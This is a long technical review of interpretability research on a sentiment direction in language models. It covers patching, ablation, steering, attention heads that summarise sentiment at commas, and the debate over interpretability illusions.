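The flip percentages seem to come from small samples. The template percentages are all multiples of 1/22. The SST percentages all fit a count out of 155, and some, such as 16.8% and 0.6%, can't come from a count out of 460. If 155 is the right number, the 53.5% for DAS has a standard error of about four points. Its lead over the simpler methods is far larger than that, but the order among the other four means little because the highest and lowest differ by only eight cases.

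The researchers picked the best layer using the test data, which makes every entry somewhat too high, although the random direction had the same advantage. They also kept only reviews that the model classified correctly, which probably excluded subtler reviews, where a single direction might matter less.

### Why DAS has a larger effect

If all five methods approximate one direction, as Tigges and colleagues concluded from the cosine similarities, it is surprising that DAS flips three to four times as many SST predictions as the others. But the cosines came from the first layer of GPT-2 small, and the patching results come from the best layers of Pythia-1.4b, where the directions may agree less.

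DAS has 3.1 times as many flips as mean difference but only 1.7 times the average shift, partly because of how flips are counted. If the two texts in a pair have logit differences of equal size and opposite sign, a shift of 50% brings the difference to zero, and anything beyond that is a flip. The average shift for DAS is 47.0%, close to this threshold, while the average for mean difference is 27.5%, well below it.

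Simple geometry can account for much of the rest. Let Δ be the difference between the two texts' vectors at a token, and let w be the gradient of the logit difference, which points the way that a small change in the vector raises it fastest. Patching along u moves the vector by u · Δ, and each unit of that movement changes the logit difference by about u · w. For small changes, then,

change in logit difference ≈ (u · Δ)(u · w).

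The mean-difference method sets u along the average Δ. DAS maximises the whole product, which puts the unit vector u halfway between Δ and w. Suppose that Δ and w have length 1 and are 60° apart. If u lies along Δ, the product is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If u lies halfway between them, it is 30° from each and the product is 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.75, or 50% more. The cosine between these two choices of u is 0.87, almost exactly what Tigges and colleagues measured between the two methods' directions in GPT-2 small. Two directions this similar can therefore have considerably different effects.

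The gap is therefore compatible with all five methods finding something in common. But the same geometry means DAS may add a component that moves the output easily, even if positive and negative texts differ little along it. The 109.8% shift on the templates fits this explanation, because it means the DAS patch pushed the model further than the real text did. Copying every token's whole vector from the other text would give exactly 100%, since the rest of the run would be identical to the run on that text. A later section discusses whether such a patch can mislead researchers about what the model normally uses. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may overfit and may push activations outside their usual range, and they included simpler methods such as logistic regression as a check.

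Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, measured how much of the advantage of DAS comes from its power to force an output. They patched single directions in the same family of Pythia models on 29 grammatical tasks, such as choosing "is" after "author" and "are" after "authors". Their measure was the logarithm of the factor by which patching changed the odds between the two answers. They also trained each method on a control task with arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs, an idea they took from Hewitt and Liang, and adjusted the scores for success on it. These are the averages for Pythia-1.4b:

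| | DAS | Linear probe | Mean difference | 2-means | PCA | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effect | 9.58 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 2.02 | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| After adjusting for the control task | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 | 1.94 | 1.87 | 0.03 |

DAS had nearly three times the effect of the linear probe before the adjustment, but a smaller effect than both the probe and mean difference after it. Much of its advantage on these tasks evidently came from its ability to produce whatever output it was trained to.

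Tigges and colleagues ran no such control, so their DAS results may contain some of the same effect. But their test was harder in one respect. Arora and colleagues trained and tested each direction on sentences from the same template, while Tigges and colleagues trained the sentiment direction on templates and tested it on film reviews. The answers also changed, from words like "great" and "terrible" in training to "Positive" and "Negative" in testing. An arbitrary link between a few adjectives and a few answers would be unlikely to survive both changes, so some of the advantage of DAS on SST is probably real, but we can't tell from these experiments how much.

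### Patching more than one dimension

DAS can also learn several directions at right angles to one another and patch them together:

h → h + (s′₁ − s₁)u₁ + (s′₂ − s₂)u₂ + …

With more dimensions to adjust, the method should do at least as well on its training data. In Pythia-1.4b, adding a second and third dimension barely changed the shift on templates, which stayed near 110%. Results got worse on SST, where flips fell from 53.5% with one dimension to 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three, and the shift fell from 47.0% to 42.8% and 35.9%.

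Tigges and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. Adding dimensions improved the fit to the film adjectives but not performance on a different template about a character's mood. The extra dimensions seem to have captured details specific to the film template.

This is a good reason to use one dimension when the training data are this narrow, but it is weaker evidence that sentiment itself has only one. The templates contrast plainly positive adjectives with plainly negative ones, so DAS could not learn from them, for example, the difference between mild and intense approval. If the sample was 155 cases, the difference between one dimension and two also amounts to seven flips, which is within the noise.

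### Removing the direction from every token

Patching shows that changing the value along the direction can change the model's answer. Tigges and colleagues also tested whether Pythia-2.8b could still classify reviews without the direction. They appended "Review Sentiment:" to SST reviews and counted an answer as correct if the right label was more probable than the wrong one and among the model's ten most likely next tokens. They kept only reviews that the model classified correctly, so accuracy before the intervention was 100% by construction. They also required each review to contain at least one comma, because they wanted to study punctuation as well.

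They then removed the DAS direction from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell to 62%, and the logit difference shrank by 71%. Removing random directions in the same way changed either figure by less than 1%.

The abstract of the 2023 preprint describes the drop in accuracy from 100% to 62% as a loss of "76% of above-chance classification accuracy". This figure assumes that chance accuracy is 50%, so the model lost 38 of the 50 points it had above chance. But a damaged model may not guess evenly between the two labels. If it answered "positive" to everything, its accuracy would equal the share of positive reviews in the selected set, which could be above or below 50%. The raw accuracies are easier to interpret because they need no assumption about chance.

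Accuracy started at 100%, so any disturbance could lower it but not raise it, and some of the selected reviews may have been close calls. The results for random directions show that this did not matter much for disturbances of their size.

Random directions may remove too little to be a fair control. In a space of n dimensions, removing a random direction takes away on average 1/n of a vector's squared length, which is about 0.04% in Pythia-2.8b, with its 2,560 dimensions. Removing the sentiment direction may take away far more, which would disturb the model more whatever the direction represents. In two Qwen2.5 models, Khan and colleagues found that removing a space spanned by emotion directions took away 4.66% and 8.10% of the squared length, while removing random spaces with the same number of dimensions took away only 0.77% and 0.35%. A fairer control would remove equal amounts, or would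 remove other directions along which real text varies as much. Tigges and colleagues do not report how much their sentiment directions removed.

It also helps to check whether removing a random direction changes the model's output at all. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes this check in an ablation experiment on a different behaviour in an 80-layer model. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour remained. The same paper explains that the removal has to cover every layer because later layers can write the component back if it is removed at only one.

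Even after the direction was removed at every layer, Pythia-2.8b kept 29% of its logit difference and classified 62% of the reviews correctly. The model must have had some sentiment information outside that direction, unless the remaining correct answers came from a general preference for one label. The evidence suggests that the model relied heavily on the direction for these reviews, but does not show that the direction was its only source of sentiment information.

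These models were small even for 2023, the largest having 2.8 billion parameters. Researchers have since repeated the basic comparison on other models. For example, *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a valence direction lowered sentiment accuracy in three language models, while removing random directions did not.

### Adding the direction

Tigges and colleagues tried activation addition in GPT-2 small. Their prompt was the start of a favourable review by a writer who loved the film: "I thought the movie was just very". While the model continued the text, they added the sentiment direction, multiplied by a negative coefficient, to the first layer. They then had GPT-4 classify the continuations, which became gradually more negative as the coefficient grew in magnitude. By −17 they were extremely negative but still at least partly coherent.

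Adding the direction provides the weakest evidence of the three interventions. The experiment used one prompt and pushed only from positive to negative. It had no comparison with random directions, and another language model did the grading. The prompt also ends where an evaluative word has to follow, so making negative adjectives more likely would be enough to turn the whole continuation negative. Tigges and colleagues were wary of moving activations outside their normal range, and relied on the smoothness of the change and the patching results to argue that the effect was meaningful.

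Khan and colleagues provide the missing comparison, although they measured classification answers, not generated text. They computed a mean-difference direction from labelled examples of each dataset and added it at every token of the text to be classified, at a middle layer of the smaller and larger Qwen2.5 models. They set the size of the addition to 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the length of the token's vector. They also added each of 50 random directions in the same amounts, which avoids the difference in the size of the activation change that weakens the ablation control.

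They measured the change in log-probability of the answer "positive" relative to "negative", averaged over pushes in both directions. At 5%, the results were:

| Change in log-probability margin | Sentiment direction | Median of 50 random directions | Largest of 50 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 0.5B | 1.185 | 0.042 | 0.219 |
| SST-2, 3B | 2.326 | 0.140 | 0.473 |
| Tweets, 0.5B | 0.398 | 0.057 | 0.187 |
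| Tweets, 3B | 1.305 | 0.136 | 0.590 |

A change of 1.185 multiplies the odds of "positive" over "negative" by about 3.3, and a change of 2.326 multiplies them by about 10. The sentiment direction had a larger effect than any of the random directions in all four settings. Its effect ranged from more than five times the largest random effect on SST-2 in the 0.5B model to about twice the largest on tweets. The response grew almost in proportion to the push. In the 0.5B model on SST-2, it was 0.237 at 1% and 0.593 at 2.5%, as expected if the direction affects the output smoothly over this range.

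Khan and colleagues found each direction using labels from the same dataset, so this tests causal effect but not transfer. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because most have little to do with anything the model represents. A direction for formality or text length would be a more demanding comparison.

A model may respond to an added direction without using that direction under normal conditions. Steering can produce activation values that ordinary text never does, and it shows only that later layers react to them. This makes steering useful for controlling the model, but patching and ablation test more directly how the model classifies an unaltered review.

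### Two simpler explanations and the middle layers

These results leave open whether the direction represents sentiment in any general sense. It might only mark which individual words are positive or negative, or it might represent a tendency to output "good" rather than "bad".

Tigges and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing layers. They fitted directions on templates, patched them at the same layer on SST reviews followed by "Overall the movie was very", and measured the logit difference between "good" and "bad". Patching worked best near the middle of the network, whereas they argued it should work best in the first or last layer if the direction came simply from the input word embeddings. Their "speculative hypothesis" is that the model forms abstract concepts in its intermediate layers, where its knowledge of sentiment is most prominent.

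There were already other reasons to doubt the explanation based on output words. Only one of the five methods, DAS, used the model's predictions to find its direction. The SST effects also appeared in two tests with different answer pairs, "Positive" and "Negative" in one and "good" and "bad" in the other. A preference for one particular word would not explain both results, though a general preference for positive words over negative ones could.

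The decline in late layers supports this case less than it might seem. A change to an earlier token affects the prediction only by reaching the final token through the remaining layers. Few remain near the end of the network, so patching the words of a review there would have little effect whatever the direction represented. Patching the final token could still work, but the researchers had fitted the direction at an adjective in the middle of a sentence. In the last layers, the vector at that position mostly carries information for predicting the word after the adjective, so a direction found there may not work at the final token.

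The weak results in early layers are better evidence against the word-level explanation, but they rule out only its simplest version. In those layers, a word split into fragments may not yet have a clear sentiment, and adjectives and verbs may encode sentiment differently. A direction for word sentiment could therefore also transfer best in the middle layers, after the model has combined the fragments and the encodings have become more alike. Patching it there would change each word's apparent sentiment, and later layers could add these up to get the overall sentiment.

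Most SST reviews can't help distinguish this account from one in which the direction tracks the overall judgement. Reviews like "not without its charms" could help, because their wording and verdict differ. The earlier examples with negated words could also help, but Tigges and colleagues did not patch them to test whether the reversal in sentiment activation changes the prediction.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, gives a reason to doubt that sentiment has a single best depth. He used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and 100 sets of prompts. In one set, the writer has been accepted into a PhD programme, rejected from it, or only sent an email about it. Venkatesh inserted activations from the good-news or bad-news prompt into a run on the neutral prompt, one layer at a time, and recorded which layer changed the output most. The effect peaked at 53–66% of the model's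 depth for good news and at 14–27% for bad news. He suggests that a word like "rejected" is distinctive enough for the early layers to detect, while a warm response requires more context.

If that is right, a curve that averages over both kinds of text, as the SST curve seems to, could hide two different peaks. But the results aren't directly comparable. Venkatesh replaced whole vectors, which carry everything that differs between two prompts, while Tigges and colleagues replaced one component. Venkatesh's list of negative answers is also mostly flat words such as "okay", "noted" and "fine" (the main exception is "sorry"), so a low score may reflect a lack of warmth more than negative sentiment.

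A more serious problem is that his description of the procedure doesn't specify which tokens he patched, only that he replaced the residual stream at a layer. If he replaced it at every token, the patched run would exactly reproduce the run on the good-news or bad-news prompt, whichever layer he chose, and any peak would be numerical noise. The two depths are informative only if he replaced it at some tokens and not others.

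## Where the model writes and reads sentiment

Changing the sentiment direction changes predictions, but doesn't show how sentiment information gets from a word like "superb" to the final prediction. Tigges and colleagues traced this route in GPT-2 small and Pythia-2.8b. Some of the information went directly to the end of the prompt. The rest first collected at commas, names and other tokens that have no sentiment of their own, a pattern they called the summarization motif.

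In a transformer, information moves from one token to another only through attention heads. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, 12 in each of its 12 layers. For the token at position i, a head computes a weight Aᵢⱼ for each token j from the start of the text up to i. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head then adds

Aᵢ₁v₁ + Aᵢ₂v₂ + … + Aᵢᵢvᵢ

to token i's vector, where vⱼ, the value vector, depends only on token j's own vector. Researchers say that a head reads from the tokens with large weights and writes to token i.

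### Nine attention heads in GPT-2 small

The film template ends with "This movie is". The simplest way to predict the next word would be for attention heads at "is" to read directly from the adjective and the verb.

Tigges and colleagues used path patching to look for the attention heads involved. In pairs of prompts with opposite sentiment, they replaced only one head's contribution to one chosen destination with its contribution from the other prompt. When the destination was the model's final output, four heads each changed the logit difference by at least 5%. They then made some of these heads the destination and searched for earlier heads that fed into them. To check which positions each head read from, they multiplied its attention weights by the lengths of the value vectors, because a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing to the head's output.

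One of the four heads read mainly from the second "movie", in "This movie is", and another read from both that token and the adjective. Two earlier heads read the adjective and verb and wrote the sentiment information to that "movie" token. Lowering the thresholds added three weaker heads, for a total of nine. In the table, 8.5 means head 5 of layer 8.

| Role | Heads | Read from | Write to |
|---|---|---|---|
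| Summary writers | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | Adjective and verb | Second "movie" |
| Summary readers | 8.5, 9.2, 9.10 | Second "movie" (9.2 also reads the adjective) | Final "is" |
| Direct readers | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | Adjective and verb | Final "is" |

The summary plays a minor role in this template. Patching what heads 7.1 and 7.5 sent to the summary readers shifted the logit difference by only 7% and 4%. But the effect is specific to "movie", the only position where the output of attention heads mattered in this way.

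To find out how much of the circuit depends on the sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues patched the whole circuit at the adjective and verb. Patching only the part of the activations along the direction flipped 58.3% of predictions and lowered the logit difference by 54.8%. Patching the full activations flipped 97% and lowered it by 75%. The flip rates probably exaggerate the gap, because a prediction typically flips once the logit difference has fallen by half, and 54.8% is only just past that point. The single direction produced 73% of the full effect on the logit difference (54.8 out of 75). The rest may come from sentiment information in other directions, or from other differences between words like "superb" and "dreadful" that affect the next word.

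### Neurons that respond to negation

Attention heads move information between tokens, while neurons process it within each token. A neuron computes a number from a token's vector, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. If the fixed vector points along the sentiment direction, the neuron raises or lowers the sentiment activation.

Tigges and colleagues compared these fixed vectors with the sentiment direction in GPT-2 small. A few neurons had much higher cosine similarities than the rest, and several of those they inspected respond to negation or contrast. One, in layer 3, activates on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". Another responds to negative words after contractions such as "didn't", and a third to "but" after "not bad". A fourth seems to respond to "however" or "on the other hand" after something negative.

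Comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate" showed where the "hesitate" neuron gets some of its input. One source is an attention head in layer 1 that, at "hesitate", reads from the previous word if it is "not" but not if it is "always". Another is a neuron in layer 2 that is active on "hesitate" only after "always". The "hesitate" neuron therefore combines the word with its context.

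Neurons like these could explain why the sentiment activation of negated words changed sign between the first and tenth layers in the earlier test. But the researchers describe the examples as anecdotal, and they did not switch off any of the neurons to see whether the reversal disappeared.

### Two characters with opposite feelings

A model could complete the film template by adding up the sentiment of the individual words. Tigges and colleagues also used a task where this would not work. In one of their short stories, John "hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", while Mary loves parties and joins them. Both receive an invitation to a grand gala, and the story ends with "John feels very". The logit difference is the score for "excited" minus the score for "nervous".

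Every story contains one character who loves parties and one who hates them, and across the stories the final sentence names each character equally often. The total sentiment of the words is therefore the same whether the answer should be "excited" or "nervous", so the model has to connect each preference with the right person. Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model found that could do this.

They identified the five heads with the largest effect on the model's answer. At the final "very", these heads read mostly from the repeated name or from "feels". Those two tokens drew mainly on the comma after the relevant preference, the one in "John hates parties,". Some of the information thus seems to move from the phrase to its comma, then to the repeated name and "feels", and then to "very". This would also let a single sentiment direction serve both characters, because it can have a negative value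 at John's comma and a positive one at Mary's. The researchers did not fully work out how the model writes the information to the comma.

The comma is a convenient place to write the sentiment because it is the first token after the whole phrase. At "John", a left-to-right model has not yet processed the words that show what John thinks of parties.

To measure how much the commas matter, Tigges and colleagues froze the attention weights and replaced value vectors with those from a story in which the preferences were reversed. Otherwise, changing a comma could also change how strongly later tokens read from it, because heads compute their weights from the tokens' vectors. Suppose "feels" normally takes 60% of its input from the comma and 40% from "hates", and both have the value −2. Changing the comma's value to +2 with fixed weights gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0.4. Without freezing, if the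 weight on the comma fell to 10%, the result would be 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.6, and the comma would look unimportant even though it normally supplies most of the input.

| Value vectors replaced in Pythia-2.8b | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Phrases and their commas | −75% |
| Phrases only, commas kept at their original values | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The two commas therefore mattered about as much as the phrases before them. With the attention weights frozen, each head's output is a simple sum over tokens, so it is not very surprising that the separate effects add up to the combined one. Freezing also limits the test, which measures how much information the commas supply under the original attention weights. The model might partly compensate if those weights could change.

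Different heads seemed to handle the two sources. Some responded mainly to patching the phrases and others to patching the commas, while one responded strongly to both. Tigges and colleagues take this as a sign that reading summaries may be a separate ability from attending to emotional words.

They then tested whether distance makes the summaries more important. They ended each preference phrase with a period ("John loves parties.") and inserted irrelevant text after it, for example about the character's hat. The ratio below divides the effect of patching the periods by the effect of patching the phrases before them.

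| Irrelevant tokens after each phrase | Effect of periods relative to phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 irrelevant tokens, the periods mattered 15% more than the phrases. This ratio does not show whether the periods' effect grew or the phrases' effect shrank, and four lengths of filler are weak evidence of a trend. The researchers call the result a first step, but suggest that summaries may become more important in models that handle longer texts.

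### Commas in film reviews

In the mood stories, replacing a comma's whole value vector shows that the comma holds information about the character's preference, but not that this information lies along the sentiment direction. The stories are also artificial. Tigges and colleagues addressed both problems with the SST reviews they had used when removing the direction from every token. Each of these reviews contains at least one comma.

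This time they removed the direction only at the commas. In a separate test, they used mean ablation, replacing each comma's entire vector, layer by layer, with the average comma vector from the dataset. This erases everything that distinguishes one comma from another.

| Intervention in Pythia-2.8b on SST | Drop in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction removed at all tokens | 71% | 62% |
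| Sentiment direction removed at commas | 18% | 82% |
| Whole comma vector replaced with the average | 17% | 81% |
| Random directions removed at all tokens | under 1% | over 99% |

Removing the direction at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with 38 for removing it everywhere, so the researchers conclude that nearly half of the direction's contribution to accuracy passes through the commas. Measured by the logit difference, the share is only a quarter (18 out of 71). Accuracy may give a higher share because a small disturbance can change the model's answer when the two answers are nearly tied. A quarter is still a lot for commas, particularly since nobody selected the reviews for having commas after emotional phrases.

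Replacing the whole vector hurt classification only slightly more than removing the sentiment direction. This suggests that most of what the commas contribute to the classification lies along that direction. The comparison is not exact, because mean ablation sets the sentiment activation to the average for commas rather than to zero.

The experiment doesn't compare punctuation with other neutral tokens, so its result also fits a model that spreads sentiment over all later tokens. In a left-to-right model, any token after an emotional word can pick up its sentiment, so "the" or "film" might hold as much of it as a comma does. Removing the direction at an equal number of such tokens would show whether punctuation has a special role.

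### Punctuation in later studies

*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a trained decoder could reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's vectors. In OPT, Phi and Llama models, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" gave some of the best reconstructions, while nouns gave some of the worst. If sentiment follows the same pattern, commas would hold more of it than nouns such as "film", but perhaps no more than "the".

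Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted all punctuation from the questions in two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points in four models. It fell by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong-4k, where the relevant facts are scattered through a long text. The larger loss on long texts is consistent with the growing role of periods in the mood stories. But deleting a comma also removes a cue to the sentence's structure and produces text unlike the models' training data, so the drop might have nothing to do with information stored at the comma.

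The vector of a period can encode the whole sentence before it, not just a summary. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained decoders to recover the sentence word for word from that vector. They tested seven language models, including GPT-2 XL and the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, at five layers each. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", drawn from a vocabulary of 80 nouns and 16 verbs, the decoders recovered every sentence exactly, even at the first layer. They typically recovered over 85% of short word lists and over 50% of more complex sentences exactly.

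McCoy and colleagues point out that this does not show whether the language models use the information, since the decoders were new networks. They tested use in a further experiment on one model, GPT-OSS-20b, but they replaced the vectors of nearly all the input tokens, so the result does not isolate the effect of the periods.

Two studies intervened on punctuation in a logic task. The prompts give facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round", and ask whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. In *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, Chauhan and Geiger report that GPT-2 small fine-tuned on this task collects crucial information about rules and sentences at periods.

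In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with a DeepSeek and a Gemma model, all trained on the task. One layer at a time, they either set the vectors of periods and question marks to zero or kept only those and set the rest to zero. They counted punctuation as necessary if the first change ruined accuracy and as sufficient if the second preserved it. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's.

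The GPT-2 result depends largely on the question mark. In the last five layers, accuracy stayed high when the question mark was the only token left and fell when it was the only one removed. The question mark seems to come at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, so its vector would be essential in late layers even if punctuation had no special role. Periods were necessary only in the first five layers and were not sufficient there.

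In the same study, Chauhan and colleagues avoided this problem with a more specific test. They replaced the vector at the first period with one from another prompt, then asked about the fact before the period in that other prompt. If the period carries the fact, the model should answer as if it had read that fact. In GPT-2, the replacement worked best at layer 4. The 2025 preprint, *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, reports that the success rate in DeepSeek jumped from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back, while in Gemma the replacement had almost no effect. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, replacing the words of the first sentence stopped working at about the same layer, as one would expect if the information had moved from the words to the period by then.

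The researchers suggest the models may differ because of their context windows (the amount of text they can process at once) or because Gemma learned from another model's outputs. GPT-2 has the shortest window of the three and Gemma the longest. If window length is the reason, reliance on periods declines as windows grow, which is the opposite of what Tigges and colleagues expected. The logic task differs too much from the mood stories to decide between them. None of these later studies repeats the comma experiment on sentiment.

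## Whether the interventions show that the model uses the direction

Changing a model's activation along the sentiment direction can reverse its judgement of a review, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to reach its judgement. The patch might affect the output through an otherwise inactive pathway, or the fitting method might have chosen a direction that later layers hardly use. Ablation can also mislead, because removing a component can cause unrelated damage and other parts of the model can compensate for the loss.

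### How a patch can work through an idle direction

A patch along a direction v works only if the two texts differ along v and the later layers respond to changes along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, pointed out that v can meet these conditions with two unrelated parts. One part, which they call disconnected, varies with the concept but does not affect later computation. The other, which they call dormant, can change the output but has the same value on both texts.

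Two dimensions are enough for an example. Suppose that the first coordinate is 2 on positive text and −2 on negative text, and that no later layer reads it. The second coordinate is 0 on all text, but later layers do read it, and a negative value there favours "terrible" over "great". The model gets its actual information about sentiment from somewhere else. Now take v = (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two axes. The positive text (2, 0) has the value 1.41 along v, and the negative text (−2, 0) has −1.41. Patching the negative value into the positive text gives

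(2, 0) + (−1.41 − 1.41) × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, −2).

| Patch from negative into positive text | Resulting vector | Coordinate that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate only | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate only | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Along v | (0, −2) | −2 |

Only the patch along v changes the prediction, and it creates a vector that neither text would produce. Copying everything from the negative text has no effect. DAS tends to find such directions because it maximises the effect of the patch. In the notation of the section on patching, the difference Δ between the texts and the gradient w are at right angles here, and the product (u · Δ)(u · w) is largest when u is halfway between them.

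Makelov and colleagues found a case close to this in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence that names Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to pick the other name. The neurons of layer 8, together called its MLP, lie between these heads but had seemed to play no significant part. These 3,072 neurons write into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations cannot affect the output.

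The researchers ran DAS on these neurons and, separately, on the residual stream after layer 8. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again, using names and sentences that were not in the training data for DAS. In the table, a drop of 100% means that the average logit difference between the two names fell to zero.

| Patched in GPT-2 small | Drop in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
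|---|---|---|
| MLP, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, DAS direction without disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction without disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

One direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the logit difference, although patching all the neurons slightly increased it. Most of the effect disappeared without the part that cannot reach the output. The direction in the residual stream behaved quite differently and kept most of its effect. (Later heads between them read every part of the residual stream, so the researchers had to approximate its disconnected part by what the three main name-copying heads do not read.)

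They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, and DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. The MLP direction's effect therefore came more from the MLP's place in the network than from anything the MLP had learned.

### Whether the effect is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed DAS, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about how the network represents information.

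They first questioned whether there was an effect to explain, since by their standards a direction that flips 4% of predictions is a failure to find anything. In their own rerun, DAS flipped about 70% of predictions in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They also warned that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so three that each remove half of the logit difference would reliably flip the prediction. The two groups agree that GPT-2 small keeps the information about name order in the residual stream and not in this MLP.

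Wu and colleagues' main technical argument uses a small network that Makelov and colleagues had given as an illustration. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The third value carries the signal, but patching along the mixture of the first and second values, as in the example above, also makes the network output the other input. Wu and colleagues applied the test for an illusion to the third value itself. They removed the part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), that cannot affect the output, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along this remainder, the output was 1.8 instead of 5. The test thus apparently classed the third value's direction as an illusion, although it was the one direction that everyone considered genuine.

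This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1. Rescaled to that length, the remainder is (0, 0.89, 0.45), the patch turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales, but they claim that this would make the loss larger, when it actually makes it smaller. Even with rescaling, the test doesn't separate the two directions in this network. The output depends on only one combination of the hidden values, so the supposedly illusory direction has the same remainder and also passes. Wu and colleagues were right that the test can fail to separate good directions from bad ones, but their example shows this for a different reason than the one they gave.

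Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate DAS direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Training on a single pair can produce a direction that simply makes the model give the other answer. Wu and colleagues argue that DAS, like any trained model, needs many training examples and separate test examples. The peer-reviewed version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), is closer to this view, stating that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply by Wu and colleagues.

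### What the simpler fitting methods rule out

Tigges and colleagues trained DAS on a few dozen adjectives, a small dataset by this standard, but the direction still worked on film reviews. They also patched the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend as safer. At any one layer, everything the later layers receive passes through the residual stream, so a patch there can't act through a side component that the normal signal bypasses, as happened with the MLP.

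A DAS direction in the residual stream could still have a milder form of this problem if it combines a component that varies with sentiment but that later layers barely use with one that they do use but that barely varies. An overshoot, such as the DAS patch shifting predictions by more than 100% on the film templates, is not enough to identify an illusion. The residual-stream direction for name order also had a larger effect than copying the whole vector (140.7% against 123.6%), and it passed the other checks.

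The size of the effect doesn't show whether the model uses the direction either. Makelov and colleagues define 100% as reducing the logit difference to zero, whereas Tigges and colleagues define it as fully reversing the difference. The suspect MLP direction's 46.7% is therefore about 23% on Tigges and colleagues' scale, which is within the range of the simpler methods' results on film reviews.

A dormant direction has, by definition, nearly the same value on positive and negative text, so it contributes almost nothing to the directions found by the simpler methods (mean difference, 2-means and PCA). In the two-dimensional example, all three would choose the first axis, and patching along it would do nothing. When directions from these methods do change predictions, as they did on film reviews, a dormant part is therefore an unlikely explanation.

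The check could miss a component that varies between the adjectives in the templates but is dormant in real reviews. Still, the illusion is mainly a concern for the additional effect of DAS over mean difference. The effect of mean difference may even be an underestimate, because that direction includes whatever differs between positive and negative text, whether or not later layers use it.

Logistic regression offers less protection than the other three methods because it can put a large weight on directions along which the activations hardly vary, if those directions happen to help separate the classes.

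### Probes that favour quiet directions

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) explains how a probe for a numerical target comes to favour such directions. It compares ordinary least squares, which minimises only the squared prediction error, with ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weight vector. A larger λ means stronger regularization, which favours smaller weights.

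The formula is simple if the activations are described by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with one another. With n examples, the weight on each component is

w = cov / (variance + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the component and the target in the sample, and variance measures how much the component itself varies. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares.

The trouble comes from dividing by a small variance. Even a component unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it in any finite sample, typically the product of their two standard deviations divided by √n. For illustration, take 8,000 examples, a target with a standard deviation of 1, and two components:

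| | Informative component | Quiet, unrelated component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.01 |
| Covariance with target | 1 | 0.00011 (by chance) |
| Weight with λ = 0 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| Weight with λ = 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.00009 |

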